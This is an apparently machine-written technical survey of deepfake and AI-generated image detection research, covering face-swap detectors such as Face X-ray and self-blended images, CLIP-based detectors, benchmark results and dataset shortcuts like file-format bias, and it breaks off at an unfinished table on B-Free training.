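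According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models. The best model on the public test set was 82.56% accurate. A different model, by Selim Seferbekov, won on the hidden set with an accuracy of 65.18%. It had ranked fourth on the public set, but Meta does not give its accuracy there, so the 17-point difference is only a rough guide to how far any one model's accuracy fell. The model that finished second on the hidden set had ranked 37th on the public one.

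Dolhansky and colleagues report the results on the hidden test clips separately by source. The organisers ranked entries by log loss, the same cross-entropy that detectors minimise in training. The winner's log loss was 0.198 on the actors' clips and 0.661 on the internet clips. Scoring every clip 0.5 would give 0.693, so the winner was barely better than that on the internet clips. Yet the best models had an AUC of 0.734 on the same clips, so they usually ranked a fake above an authentic clip. The log loss was probably high because the models' scores were too extreme on the clips they got wrong.

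Changing the threshold would have helped only to a limited extent. To catch 90% of the fakes among the internet clips, the winning model needed a threshold so low that only 54% of the clips it flagged were fake. If half of the internet clips were fake, as in the hidden set overall, flagging every clip would have been correct 50% of the time.

The internet clips differed from the training data in the people, the cameras, the swapping software and the processing all at once. Several winning teams tried to prevent overfitting by hiding parts of the face during training, such as the eyes or mouth. None of them used sensor noise or other traces of how a camera forms an image.

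### Training on the blend

Face swapping programs draw the new face in different ways, but most of them finish by blending it into the original frame. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) proposes training a detector on this blending step. The researchers first tested an XceptionNet trained on one of the four FaceForensics++ methods. Its AUC was above 0.99 on that method and much lower on the other three.

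Their own method needs no finished deepfakes. A program takes an authentic face $I_B$ as the background and compares the positions of its eyes, nose, mouth and outline with those of faces from other videos. It picks one of the 100 closest matches at random as the foreground $I_F$ and adjusts its average colour to match the background. It then draws a mask $M$ around the face, distorts the mask at random and blurs it. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the blended picture is

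$$I_M = M \odot I_F + (1-M) \odot I_B,$$

where $\odot$ means that the program multiplies pixel by pixel. From the same mask it computes a second picture, the face X-ray:

$$B = 4M(1-M).$$

Where the mask $M$ is 0 or 1, $B$ is 0. Where the two faces contribute equally, $M$ is 0.5 and $B$ is 1. Where $M$ is 0.9, $B$ is 0.36. The face X-ray of a blended picture is therefore a bright outline along the boundary, and the face X-ray of an authentic picture is black. A mask with perfectly sharp edges would also give a black X-ray, so the mask must be blurred.

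One network learns to predict the boundary $B$ from the picture alone, and a small classifier turns the prediction into a score. The training loss gives the boundary prediction 100 times the weight of the classifier's output, which forces the network to find the boundary instead of some other difference between real and fake images. It can do this because the camera and compression traces change abruptly where the two photographs meet.

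Blending two different people has a drawback. Even well-matched faces sometimes give an obviously odd result, and a detector learns little from fakes that are too easy. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, avoid this by blending a face with itself:

1. The program makes two copies of one authentic picture, a source $I_s$ and a target $I_t$. It picks one of them at random, shifts its colours and brightness, and sharpens it or lowers its resolution.
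2. It resizes the source slightly and moves it a little, so that the features no longer line up exactly.
3. It draws a mask $M$ around the face, distorts it and softens its edge. Half the time it also multiplies the mask by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, which makes the source partly transparent.
4. It mixes the two copies through the mask:

$$I_{SB} = M \odot I_s + (1-M) \odot I_t.$$

For example, at a pixel where $M$ is 0.25, a source brightness of 120 and a target brightness of 100 give a blended brightness of 105. The blended image still shows the same person, with a faint mismatch between the face and its surroundings.

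The authentic example in each training pair is the target copy, not the untouched original. If it were the original, any colour change in the target would appear only in the fakes, and the detector could use it as a shortcut. The detector cannot use identity as a shortcut either, because both pictures show the same person.

Shiohara and Yamasaki made such images from the authentic videos of FaceForensics++ and trained an ordinary image classifier on them. It had an AUC of 0.996 on the fakes in FaceForensics++, none of which it had seen in training. Its AUC was 0.932 on Celeb-DF, a set of more polished celebrity face swaps, and 0.862 on an early preview of the challenge data. Face X-ray had reached 0.712 on that preview when trained without deepfakes and 0.809 when trained with them. The improvement was smaller on the full challenge data, where training on self-blended images gave an AUC of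 0.724, compared with 0.710 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Many of those clips have noise, low resolution or strong compression, which can hide the traces of a blend.

Neither method can be expected to catch a fake that involves no blending. Such fakes include faces that a GAN or a diffusion model generates from scratch, fully generated video, and photographs that a prompt-based editor has redrawn completely. By the definition above, the correct face X-ray of such a picture is black, as it is for an authentic photograph, so a detector that flags the picture must be responding to something other than blending.

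Careless preparation can also remove the boundary. Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *PairCLIP-SWA*, used face images that were already tightly cropped. When they ran a second face detector and cropped the images again, a deepfake detector that otherwise did well was 56.05% accurate, not far above chance. They suggest the second crop removed the band around the face where blending shows. Other training settings also changed, so the crop may not explain the whole drop.

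### Results across datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now commonly train on FaceForensics++ with light compression and test on other datasets. DeepfakeBench, a shared set of code and procedures, has made this a standard test. The newest detectors mostly start from CLIP, a large model that learned to match pictures with captions. Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, compare many detectors under these conditions. The table gives the AUC for whole videos:

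| Detector | Celeb-DF | Challenge preview | Challenge data |
|---|---|---|---|
| F3Net (2020), based on frequency traces | 0.789 | 0.749 | 0.718 |
| Self-blended images (2022) | 0.906 | 0.877 | 0.752 |
| CLIP, retrained on FaceForensics++ | 0.884 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Effort (2025), based on CLIP | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.843 |
| GSD-CLIP (2026), by Shuai and colleagues | 0.964 | 0.932 | 0.883 |

The scores for self-blended images differ by up to 0.03 from those Shiohara and Yamasaki published, so leads of that size between detectors mean little. The overall rise is much larger, and on the challenge data much of it came from switching to CLIP. The plain retrained version of CLIP beats self-blended images there by 0.08, although the only fakes it was trained on were those in FaceForensics++.

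These results do not show that detectors have solved the problem that defeated the challenge winners. The organisers released only the actors' clips from the hidden test set, so the challenge column does not measure performance on internet videos. The numbers are also AUCs, so a detector can score well even if its threshold is badly placed. Tests on circulating face videos, such as those in Deepfake-Eval-2024, are better evidence of how detectors perform in use.

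DF40, a newer collection that covers many manipulation methods, helps to separate the causes of the remaining errors. Shuai and colleagues tested detectors on six of its face-swapping methods. GSD-CLIP had an average AUC of 0.978 over whole videos, compared with 0.948 for the best earlier detectors. These fakes were all made from FaceForensics++ footage, so the detector faced new manipulations of a familiar source. On the challenge data, where the people, cameras and processing also change, GSD-CLIP's AUC was 0.883. This suggests that by 2026 a new swapping method alone was a smaller obstacle than unfamiliar and degraded footage. However, the swapping methods also differ between the two tests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the footage.

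Shuai and colleagues offer another explanation for the errors. CLIP originally learned to represent what a picture shows, and after retraining it still groups faces largely by person. They measured how much more similar CLIP's representations were for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. After retraining on FaceForensics++, this gap shrank slightly on that dataset, from 0.333 to 0.317, but grew on the challenge data, from 0.392 to 0.413. The representations of misclassified faces also contained more identity information than those of correctly classified faces.

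GSD-CLIP therefore removes part of it. An untouched copy of CLIP supplies the main directions in which the descriptions of ordinary picture content vary, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. For a description $f$, the detector computes

$$\hat f = f - \lambda V V^{\top} f,$$

where $VV^{\top}f$ is the part of $f$ that lies along those directions and $\lambda$ controls how much of it to subtract. The detector sets $\lambda$ separately for each picture, in each of the network's last four layers.

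The direct evidence that identity causes the errors is modest. In a simple test with a fixed CLIP model, subtracting a fifth of the identity component raised the score from 66.4 to 67.4 on Celeb-DF and from 65.7 to 67.0 on the challenge data. Subtracting more did not consistently help. Effort also does well, even though it keeps CLIP's main directions and learns about fakes in the remaining ones. Both approaches are consistent with the useful evidence lying mostly outside the directions that describe content.

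In the main tests, GSD-CLIP estimated the directions from a whole batch of test pictures, which a tool that checks uploads one by one cannot do. A version for single pictures exists, but it takes about 15 times as long to estimate the directions.

### Tuning on the test split

Developers usually save a copy of a network, called a checkpoint, after each pass over the training data. They then keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy on a set of validation images. If they report that same accuracy as the result, it tends to be too high, because some of the chosen checkpoint's lead over the others is luck.

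Nakib and colleagues found this practice in work on DF-Wild-Cup, a 2025 competition dataset that combines eight older collections, including FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and the challenge data. The strongest published detector, CAE-Net, had an accuracy of 94.46% on 3,072 validation images, but its developers had used the same images to decide how to combine its three networks. Nakib and colleagues' own detector, PairCLIP-SWA, reached 97.04% on those images, which they had also used to choose a checkpoint. Adjusting the threshold on them as well raised the score to 97.30%. They advise treating all these figures, including their own, as upper limits.

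A rough calculation shows how much luck could add. The measured accuracy of a checkpoint with true accuracy $p$ on $n$ images varies by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 0.4 percentage points for $p = 0.95$ and $n = 3{,}072$. The best of eight equally good checkpoints would then score about half a point too high on average, or less if they tend to make the same mistakes. That is small next to the 17 points in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, but it is twice the gain from adjusting the threshold. The checkpoints were not equally good, either. Over eight passes, their accuracy moved between 90.36% and 95.70%.

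PairCLIP-SWA reduces this instability by averaging the network's weights over several passes. To see whether that helps on fresh data, Nakib and colleagues trained the same system on another face dataset, which had a separate test set that they used for neither training nor selection:

| | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Authentic test images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with the best validation score | 98.43% | 88.85% | 21.1% |
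| Average over all the later passes | 97.67% | 94.76% | 5.1% |

Selecting by validation score would have meant choosing the detector that makes twice as many errors on new images. Almost all of its additional errors were authentic photographs that it classified as fake, while its recall stayed at about 99%.

Nakib and colleagues attribute this to selecting on one set of images. Selection did lead to the worse choice, but luck alone cannot explain a drop of almost 10 points. The validation set had 39,428 images, and by the formula above, chance would move an accuracy of 98% by less than a tenth of a point. The averaged network also lost almost 3 points, so the test images were probably harder or different in kind. In a sample of ten test images, the selected checkpoint misclassified two authentic photographs, one very noisy and the other with a strong magenta cast. Training used no augmentation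 apart from mirror images, so the network may have learned to treat poor quality as a sign of forgery.

Nakib and colleagues recommend choosing a checkpoint on images that were not used to decide when to stop training, and reporting accuracy on fakes and authentic pictures separately. Shiohara and Yamasaki had kept their test data out of the choice by selecting their checkpoint on authentic videos and self-blended images made from them, so no deepfake influenced the detector before the final test.

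## Generated images: a detector trained on a single generator

A detector for fully generated pictures has to find traces that the generator leaves, because these pictures have no blended edge and no original photograph behind them. New generators appear faster than researchers can collect examples of their output, so researchers often use a strict test in which they train the detector on pictures from one generator and see whether it recognises pictures from others.

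### The ProGAN experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained their detector on fakes from a single generator, ProGAN. They used 20 versions of it, each trained to generate images of one category, such as cars or dogs. For each category, they combined 18,000 fakes with 18,000 photographs, for a total of 720,000 images. Because the fakes and photographs showed the same kinds of objects, the detector could not use the category to tell them apart.

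The classifier was ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN) already trained to recognise everyday objects. During training, the researchers blurred half of the pictures and compressed half as JPEGs, at random strengths. They then tested the network on images from 11 generators, including ProGAN itself. Some were not GANs, but all used convolutional networks.

The table gives average precision with and without the blurring and compression. Guessing would score about 50%. The last column shows the augmented network's accuracy with a threshold chosen on ProGAN images. These accuracies come from a later paper, *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023).

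| Generator | Output | Average precision, no augmentation | Average precision, augmentation | Accuracy, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | Objects and scenes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| StyleGAN | Objects and scenes | 96.3% | 98.5% | 69.2% |
| BigGAN | Objects in 1,000 categories | 72.2% | 88.2% | 59.0% |
| CycleGAN | Photographs with a changed style or object | 84.0% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| StarGAN | Altered faces | 100% | 95.4% | 80.9% |
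| GauGAN | Scenes drawn from a layout | 67.0% | 98.1% | 79.3% |
| CRN | Scenes based on a video game | 93.5% | 98.9% | 87.6% |
| IMLE | Scenes based on a video game | 90.3% | 99.5% | 94.1% |
| SITD | Brightened night photographs | 96.2% | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| SAN | Enlarged photographs | 93.6% | 63.9% | 47.7% |
| DeepFakes | Swapped faces from FaceForensics++ | 98.2% | 66.3% | 51.1% |

Augmentation improved detection on most generators, even though the test pictures were neither blurred nor compressed. It probably weakened fragile cues specific to ProGAN, so the network had to learn more robust ones that other generators share. Augmentation made detection much worse on SAN, whose output differs from a photograph only in fine detail, which blurring removes. Applying each operation to 10% of the pictures instead of 50% was a good compromise. It raised the average over all generators from 90.8%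 to 92.6% and gave 89.0% on DeepFakes.

Training on more categories of ProGAN pictures also raised the detector's average score, from 81.3% with two categories to 91.4% with 16. Using fewer pictures from all 20 categories lowered the score much less than using fewer categories did.

The last two columns differ sharply. On StyleGAN, the network ranked fakes above photographs almost perfectly, but its accuracy was 69.2% because many fakes scored below a threshold that suited ProGAN. What the network learned from ProGAN did transfer to StyleGAN, but an operator with no StyleGAN examples for resetting the threshold would have benefited much less.

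### Why it transferred

All 11 generators enlarge a small internal image in steps, which tends to leave a repeating pattern in the frequency spectrum. To make such patterns visible, Wang and colleagues subtracted a blurred copy from each picture, which removes most of the scene, and averaged the spectra of up to 2,000 pictures per generator. For most generators, the averaged spectrum showed regular dots or lines that were absent from the spectra of photographs.

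How well a detector transfers can depend closely on these patterns. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* describes a second detector, which uses only the frequency spectrum. When Ojha and colleagues trained it on CycleGAN, it was 99.9% accurate on CycleGAN and 99.7% on StarGAN, whose spectrum has a similar grid. Its accuracy was between 48% and 52% on every other generator they tested.

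However, visible dots cannot fully explain how the ProGAN detector works, because the spectra of ProGAN and BigGAN images have few of them. The detector also still ranked ProGAN pictures perfectly after blurring, which suppresses high frequencies, so it probably relied on several traces at different scales. Visual quality was not the main cue, since for most generators the detector's scores were only weakly related to how realistic a picture looked.

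The results also suggest a limit to how well the detector generalises. Its average precision was 99.1% on StyleGAN2, a newer generator with similar building blocks to the one it was trained on. But it did no better than chance on faces that researchers had warped in Photoshop, where no network generates the pixels.

### What diffusion models changed

Ojha and colleagues ran the detector on newer generators. It flagged 3.1% of the images from a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the image. It flagged 4.7% of those from a guided diffusion model and 4.9% of those from DALL-E mini, an autoregressive generator. In each test it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the authentic images. Its accuracy was just over 50% because it classified nearly everything as authentic, not because it guessed at random.

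Their explanation is that a network needs only one reliable difference between the two sets of pictures to lower its training loss. Learning ProGAN's mark is easier than learning everything that photographs have in common, and once the network has learned that mark, learning more does little to lower the loss. The network then labels images with the mark as fake, and the authentic class becomes what they call a "sink" for everything else. A diffusion image without the mark is therefore classified as authentic, even if it has a distinctive mark of its own.

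They supported this with a plot of the network's internal features. ProGAN fakes formed one tight cluster, while ProGAN's training photographs, diffusion images and the diffusion model's training photographs mixed together in another. The averaged spectra of the diffusion images also lacked the repeated pattern seen in those of StarGAN and CycleGAN images. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* later showed that diffusion models do leave spectral traces, but a detector trained on ProGAN may not respond to them.

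A badly placed threshold could also make a detector classify nearly everything as authentic. To test this, the researchers used the correct labels to choose the best threshold for each test set. This raised the network's average accuracy over all generators from 64.7% to 76.3%, but its accuracy on latent diffusion was still only about 63%. The threshold was therefore part of the problem, but the network's scores also separated diffusion images poorly from photographs.

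Detectors trained on diffusion images have the same weakness. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on latent diffusion images, its average precision on GAN images was only about 60%. *Leveraging Hierarchical Image-Text Misalignment for Universal Fake Image Detection* (2025) also reports that detectors designed for one type of generator, whether CNNs or diffusion models, have trouble with images from unfamiliar generators.

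### A fixed encoder

If training on fakes narrows a network's features to one mark, a detector could instead take its features from a network that was never trained to tell fakes from photographs. Ojha and colleagues used the visual encoder of CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and captions. The encoder turns a picture $x$ into a list of 768 numbers, $\phi(x)$. They left the encoder unchanged and tried two simple classifiers on top of it.

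The nearest-neighbour classifier stores the lists for all the ProGAN fakes $f_i$ and photographs $r_i$. It labels a new picture fake if

$$\min_i d\big(\phi(x),\phi(f_i)\big) < \min_i d\big(\phi(x),\phi(r_i)\big), \qquad d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The distance $d$ is 0 for two lists that point in the same direction. A variant takes a vote among the nine nearest neighbours. The linear classifier instead learns one weight for each of the 768 numbers. A sigmoid function then converts the weighted sum $z = w\cdot\phi(x)+b$ into a score between 0 and 1.

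Training changes only $w$ and $b$. The classifier can therefore use only distinctions already present in CLIP's features, and cannot learn a new feature for ProGAN's particular pattern.

Ojha and colleagues tested these detectors on the 11 earlier sets and eight new ones. The new sets come from guided diffusion, DALL-E mini and two other diffusion models, latent diffusion and Glide, with three settings for each of those two. The resulting benchmark has become known as UniversalFakeDetect. These are the accuracies after training on ProGAN:

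| Detector | Other five GANs | Latent diffusion | Guided diffusion | DALL-E mini | All 19 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fully trained | 73.8% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 52.3% | 64.7% |
| CLIP, fully retrained | 65.8% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Fixed CLIP, nine neighbours | 91.8% | 91.3% | 71.1% | 81.5% | 84.3% |
| Fixed CLIP, linear | 94.3% | 94.2% | 70.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% |

Both CLIP approaches start from the same network, so the large gap between them supports the argument that retraining on one generator's images makes a detector generalise poorly. Keeping the encoder fixed is not enough, however, because fixed encoders trained to classify ImageNet, a much smaller collection of photographs, worked poorly. CLIP's broad training data seems to matter as well.

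The new detectors made more false alarms. Across the 19 sets, recall rose from about 30% with the fully trained ResNet-50 to 76% with nine nearest neighbours, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 7.4%. At the higher rates, if 2% of uploads were fake, only about one in six alarms would be correct.

Accuracy also depended on the generator's settings. The linear classifier was 94.2% accurate on images from latent diffusion with its basic settings. Accuracy fell to 73.8% when the same model, with the same number of steps, used guidance, which makes the image follow the text prompt more closely.

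The linear classifier reached an average precision of about 97% on GAN images when it was trained on latent diffusion images instead of ProGAN images. Images from the two types of generator must therefore share something that CLIP's features capture, though Ojha and colleagues could not say what it was.

### From 81% to 97% on the same benchmark

By 2026 the best of these scores had risen a long way. GSD-CLIP, the detector that subtracts picture content from CLIP's features, averages 97.3% on the 19 sets after training only on ProGAN. Shuai and colleagues put the best earlier method at 94.6%. Unlike the 2023 detectors, GSD-CLIP retrains the whole encoder. To find the content directions, it takes the features that an untouched copy of CLIP gives to small patches of the picture, and uses a singular value decomposition to compute the 64 directions in which they vary most. It then measures how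 much of the retrained network's features $f$ lies along those directions, which form the columns of the matrix $V$:

$$r = \frac{\lVert VV^{\top}f\rVert^2}{\lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

This share sets the fraction $\lambda$ of the content part that the detector subtracts:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a r+b)}}.$$

Each of the last four layers learns its own $a$ and $b$. At the start of training, $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1, so $\lambda$ is 0.88 for an image with half of its feature strength in the content directions and 0.77 for an image with a tenth. Training then adjusts $\lambda$ by changing $a$ and $b$.

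Retrained CLIP still groups the pictures in the ProGAN data by category, just as it groups faces by person, even though content does not separate fakes from photographs there. Shuai and colleagues argue that such content features outweigh the faint traces of an unfamiliar generator, so blocking them may help.

Plain retrained CLIP scored 74.6% in their comparison, but the blocking may not account for the whole gain. In face-swap tests with fixed values of $\lambda$, removing only 5% of the content part gave an average accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 84.2% for the adaptive version. If blocking matters as little for generated images as it does for face swaps, other differences in training must explain much of the improvement.

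Training a whole network on one old GAN can produce a detector that works on some diffusion models. GSD-CLIP was 99.6% accurate on latent diffusion with its basic settings and 98.2% with guidance. So a strict version of the sink argument, in which any network trained this way learns only the mark of the known fakes, is wrong. The 97.3% is an accuracy figure, so it depends on the threshold as well as on how well the detector ranks images, whereas the early average precision figures measure only ranking.

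The average is slightly inflated because it includes ProGAN and counts latent diffusion and Glide three times each. Without ProGAN, and with each generator counted once, it is 96.8%. The weakest results are 90.5% on SITD, 91.1% on SAN, 91.4% on DeepFakes and 91.9% on guided diffusion.

The benchmark's age is a more serious limitation. Every generator in it predates the 2023 paper, and the newer ones all produced images of only 256 by 256 pixels. When Shuai and colleagues trained the same system on images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a latent diffusion model, and tested it on GenImage, it averaged 93.8%, with 84.7% on Midjourney. The test sets have also been public for years, so developers can keep design choices that happen to score well on them. Unlike Deepfake-Eval-2024, the benchmark is not made up of fakes that had actually circulated.

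Even an error rate of 2.7% would be a problem when fakes are rare. If the detector misclassified 2.7% of fakes and 2.7% of photographs, and 2% of uploads were fake, about 42% of the images it flagged would be fake.

### Newer encoders

Another way to improve on the 2023 detector is to keep its simple design and replace CLIP. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, put a linear layer on several fixed encoders. They trained it on Stable Diffusion v1.4 images instead of ProGAN images, without augmentation. They also retrained the two older detectors on the same images. The in-the-wild column averages balanced accuracy over four collections from social media and online forums:

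| Detector | GenImage | In the wild |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fully trained | 70.6% | 57.1% |
| CLIP, linear | 81.7% | 61.7% |
| MetaCLIP, linear | 76.6% | 65.4% |
| MetaCLIP 2, linear | 89.2% | 84.2% |
| DINOv2, linear | 85.2% | 63.6% |
| DINOv3, linear | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| Perception Encoder, linear | 93.8% | 89.9% |

In the table, the new versions of two encoders, MetaCLIP and DINO, do far better than the old ones. MetaCLIP and Perception Encoder learned from pictures with captions, as CLIP did, while the DINO encoders learned from pictures alone. The averages don't show some large differences in false alarms. On the WildRF collection, the detector based on Perception Encoder flagged 32% of authentic pictures, and the one based on DINOv3 flagged 5%.

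Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested such classifiers on UniversalFakeDetect, also after training on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Perception Encoder scored 91.4% and DINOv3 91.1%. Both scored lower than GSD-CLIP's 97.3%, but the comparison is loose because the training images differ.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to AI-generated pictures in the newer encoders' training data, which comes from recent web pages. Without any forensic training, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder matched generated pictures most strongly with the phrase "AI generated", while CLIP matched them with phrases such as "modern design". In a second test, a DINOv3 encoder trained only on satellite images recognised 12.1% of the fakes in one collection, compared with 89.5% for the version trained on web images.

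This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Satellite datasets lack generated pictures, but they also lack almost every other kind of picture on the web. The match with "AI generated" also does not track accuracy closely. The first MetaCLIP matched that phrase more strongly in most collections too, yet scored 65.4% in the wild, while SigLIP 2, another encoder, did not and scored 82.2%.

Ojha and colleagues wanted features from a network that had not learned to separate fakes from photographs, but captions may have taught the newer encoders to make that distinction. The newer encoders may also have seen images from the generators used to test them. On a benchmark of nine recent generators, including GPT-4o and Nano Banana, MetaCLIP 2 averaged 90.7%, Perception Encoder 89.1% and DINOv3 86.4%, while CLIP with a linear layer averaged 53.1%. Zhou and colleagues say the encoders' training data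 included no images from the closed generators in this set, which suggests that the newer encoders do more than recognise familiar generators.

The encoders had learned from captions to match images with text, so Cai and colleagues compared each picture with the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" and chose the closer one. Without any detector training, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on nine in-the-wild sets with Perception Encoder, slightly above the 84.8% of an ordinary linear classifier. Using the two phrases as the starting weights of a linear classifier and then training it raised the figure to 92.9%. With MoEViE, a newer encoder, the same method reached 98.5%.

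Choosing a threshold was still a problem in a variant that started from "AI generated" alone. With Perception Encoder, raising the threshold from 0.040 to 0.075 increased accuracy on pictures in the wild from 77.1% to 96.6%, but lowered it on standard benchmarks from 95.1% to 87.7%.

Retraining can still damage the newer encoders. When Zhou and colleagues tried a light form of retraining, adding a small number of trainable weights inside Perception Encoder, accuracy on the in-the-wild collection Chameleon fell from 95.9% to as low as 63.5%. This fits a weaker version of the sink argument, that ordinary retraining on one generator tends to replace broadly useful features with narrow ones. *SSAFE* (2026) also keeps Perception Encoder fixed under a single linear layer, and focuses on choosing better training images.

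These simple classifiers still often miss fakes that have been shared or only partly edited. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, the DINOv3 detector's recall was 93.0% on original files, 71.2% after transfer through social apps and 64.7% after recapture from a screen or print. On photographs with one region regenerated by a diffusion model, it detected 45% to 61% of the edits, depending on the editing model. The researchers suggest that because the encoder summarises the whole picture, the large authentic area outweighs the small altered one.

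## Hidden cues in training data: GenImage and matched pairs

Several of the tests above used GenImage, a standard benchmark for detectors of generated images. Its photographs and generated images differ in file format and size, so a network can partly separate them without finding any trace of a generator. Researchers have mainly tried to remedy this by making each fake from an authentic photograph, so that the two differ in little except the generator's traces, or by training on a wider variety of fakes.

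### What GenImage contains

*GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines 1,331,167 photographs from ImageNet with 1,350,000 generated images, 1,350 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Six of the eight generators received a short prompt, "photo of" followed by the name of the category. The other two, ADM and BigGAN, received only the category. BigGAN is a GAN, and the other seven generators are diffusion models.

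Each generator's images come with their own photographs, which gives eight balanced subsets. The standard test is to train a detector on one subset and test it on all eight. Most researchers train on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which gave the best average in the original experiments, and *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) still follows this protocol. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network after training on two of the subsets:

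| Test images | Width and height in pixels | Trained on Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Trained on BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 512 | 99.9% | 49.9% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 512 | 99.7% | 49.9% |
| Wukong | 512 | 98.2% | 49.9% |
| GLIDE | 256 | 61.9% | 68.4% |
| VQDM | 256 | 56.6% | 50.6% |
| Midjourney v5 | 1,024 | 54.9% | 49.9% |
| ADM | 256 | 53.5% | 50.6% |
| BigGAN | 128 | 52.0% | 99.9% |
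| Average | | 72.1% | 58.6% |

The 72.1% average overstates how well the detector generalises, because it includes the training generator and two others that produce images of the same size. The average over the remaining five generators is 55.8%, not far above chance.

### A rule that uses only the file format

The photographs in GenImage are JPEG files, most saved at quality 96. The generated images are PNG files, which store every pixel exactly. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference in compression in all six datasets they examined.

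Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, 980 of them JPEGs and 20 PNGs, and 1,000 fakes that are all PNGs. A rule that flags every PNG catches all the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the photographs, so its balanced accuracy is 99%. A detector that responds to a real generator trace, catching 80% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 5% of the photographs, has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. Training would therefore favour the format rule.

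For the other rows of the table, assume that the detector catches 40% of a second generator's fakes, and that the trace survives a change of format:

| Test images | Format rule | Trace detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 99% | 87.5% |
| Fakes from the second generator, also PNG files | 99% | 67.5% |
| Original dataset, all re-saved as JPEG | 50% | 87.5% |
| Original dataset, all re-saved as PNG | 50% | 87.5% |

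When tested on a new generator, a rule that classifies images by file format seems to generalise better than a detector that looks for the generator's traces. The rule's reliance on format shows only when the format changes. A neural network receives pixels and not file names, but it can learn nearly the same rule from the marks that JPEG compression leaves in the pixels.

*RIGID* (2024) reports that DIRE, a detector with excellent published results, had learned to tell JPEG files from PNG files, because its developers had saved the photographs as JPEG and the generated images as PNG.

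The networks trained on GenImage cannot have relied on format alone, or they would have scored close to 100% on every subset. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that diffusion models trained on JPEG files learn to imitate compression marks. A network may then learn to separate real compression marks from one generator's imitation of them, which would help little with other generators.

### Removing the differences from GenImage

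Compression still had a large effect on these networks. When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the test images at quality 95, the average accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators was 53.9%, compared with the 66.9% Zhu and colleagues had measured on the original files. Most of the errors were fakes that the networks now classified as authentic.

Compression by itself made a network trained on Midjourney images more likely to classify a picture as authentic. The researchers gave the network uncompressed photographs of faces, and it classified 80.5% of them correctly. The figure rose to 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. The destruction of generators' traces cannot explain this rise, because the photographs contained no such traces.

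Image size was a second shortcut. The network resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so a typical ImageNet photograph, at around 450 pixels, shrinks more than a 256-pixel fake. The amount of resizing leaves marks the network can learn. A network trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images classified most photographs correctly but had trouble with those about the same size as the fakes.

To remove both shortcuts, the researchers kept only photographs saved at quality 96 whose sides measured 450 to 550 pixels. They compressed the fakes at the same quality and used equal numbers of photographs and fakes from each category. They could do this only for the three generators with 512-pixel images, because ImageNet has too few photographs of the other sizes. The training data shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy over the eight test subsets rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50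 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another network, Swin-T.

The researchers compressed the test fakes for the new networks but not for the old ones. This probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was, since uncompressed fakes were easier for the old networks to detect. One score fell, by about 7 points, when networks trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong. Images from the two generators are the same size, which had probably inflated the original score.

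Augmenting the training images with random JPEG compression reduces the format shortcut but does not remove it, because the photographs end up compressed twice and the fakes once, and a network can learn that difference.

### B-Free: regenerating the photograph

Matching file properties still leaves differences in content. Generated guitars, for example, may differ from ImageNet's in background, framing or style. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by making the fakes from the real photographs. The method is called B-Free, and some of the same researchers had earlier developed TruFor.

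They started with 51,517 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and cropped each to its largest central square. They gave these squares to the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with an empty mask. With nothing to replace, the model compresses the whole image, runs its diffusion steps and generates the same scene again. The result has the same content and framing as the cropped photograph, but the model has generated every pixel.

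Regenerating the photograph removes differences in subject and composition between the real and generated images, and cropping it first removes differences in shape. The detector trains on pieces of 504 by 504 pixels at their original resolution, which avoids the marks that resizing leaves. Both classes go through random blurring and compression, but their compression histories still differ.

The researchers then added two kinds of fake with changed content. In one, the model replaced an object with another of the same category, and in the other, with an object of a different category. They also made a copy of all three kinds of fake with the original pixels restored outside the object. A detector trained on these copies has to recognise a fake even when most of the picture is authentic. Each photograph therefore has six fakes, which makes 309,102 fakes in total.

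The table compares ways of making the fakes. The scores are averages over ten test sets, which cover seven generators and pictures from three social networks:

| Training fakes | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
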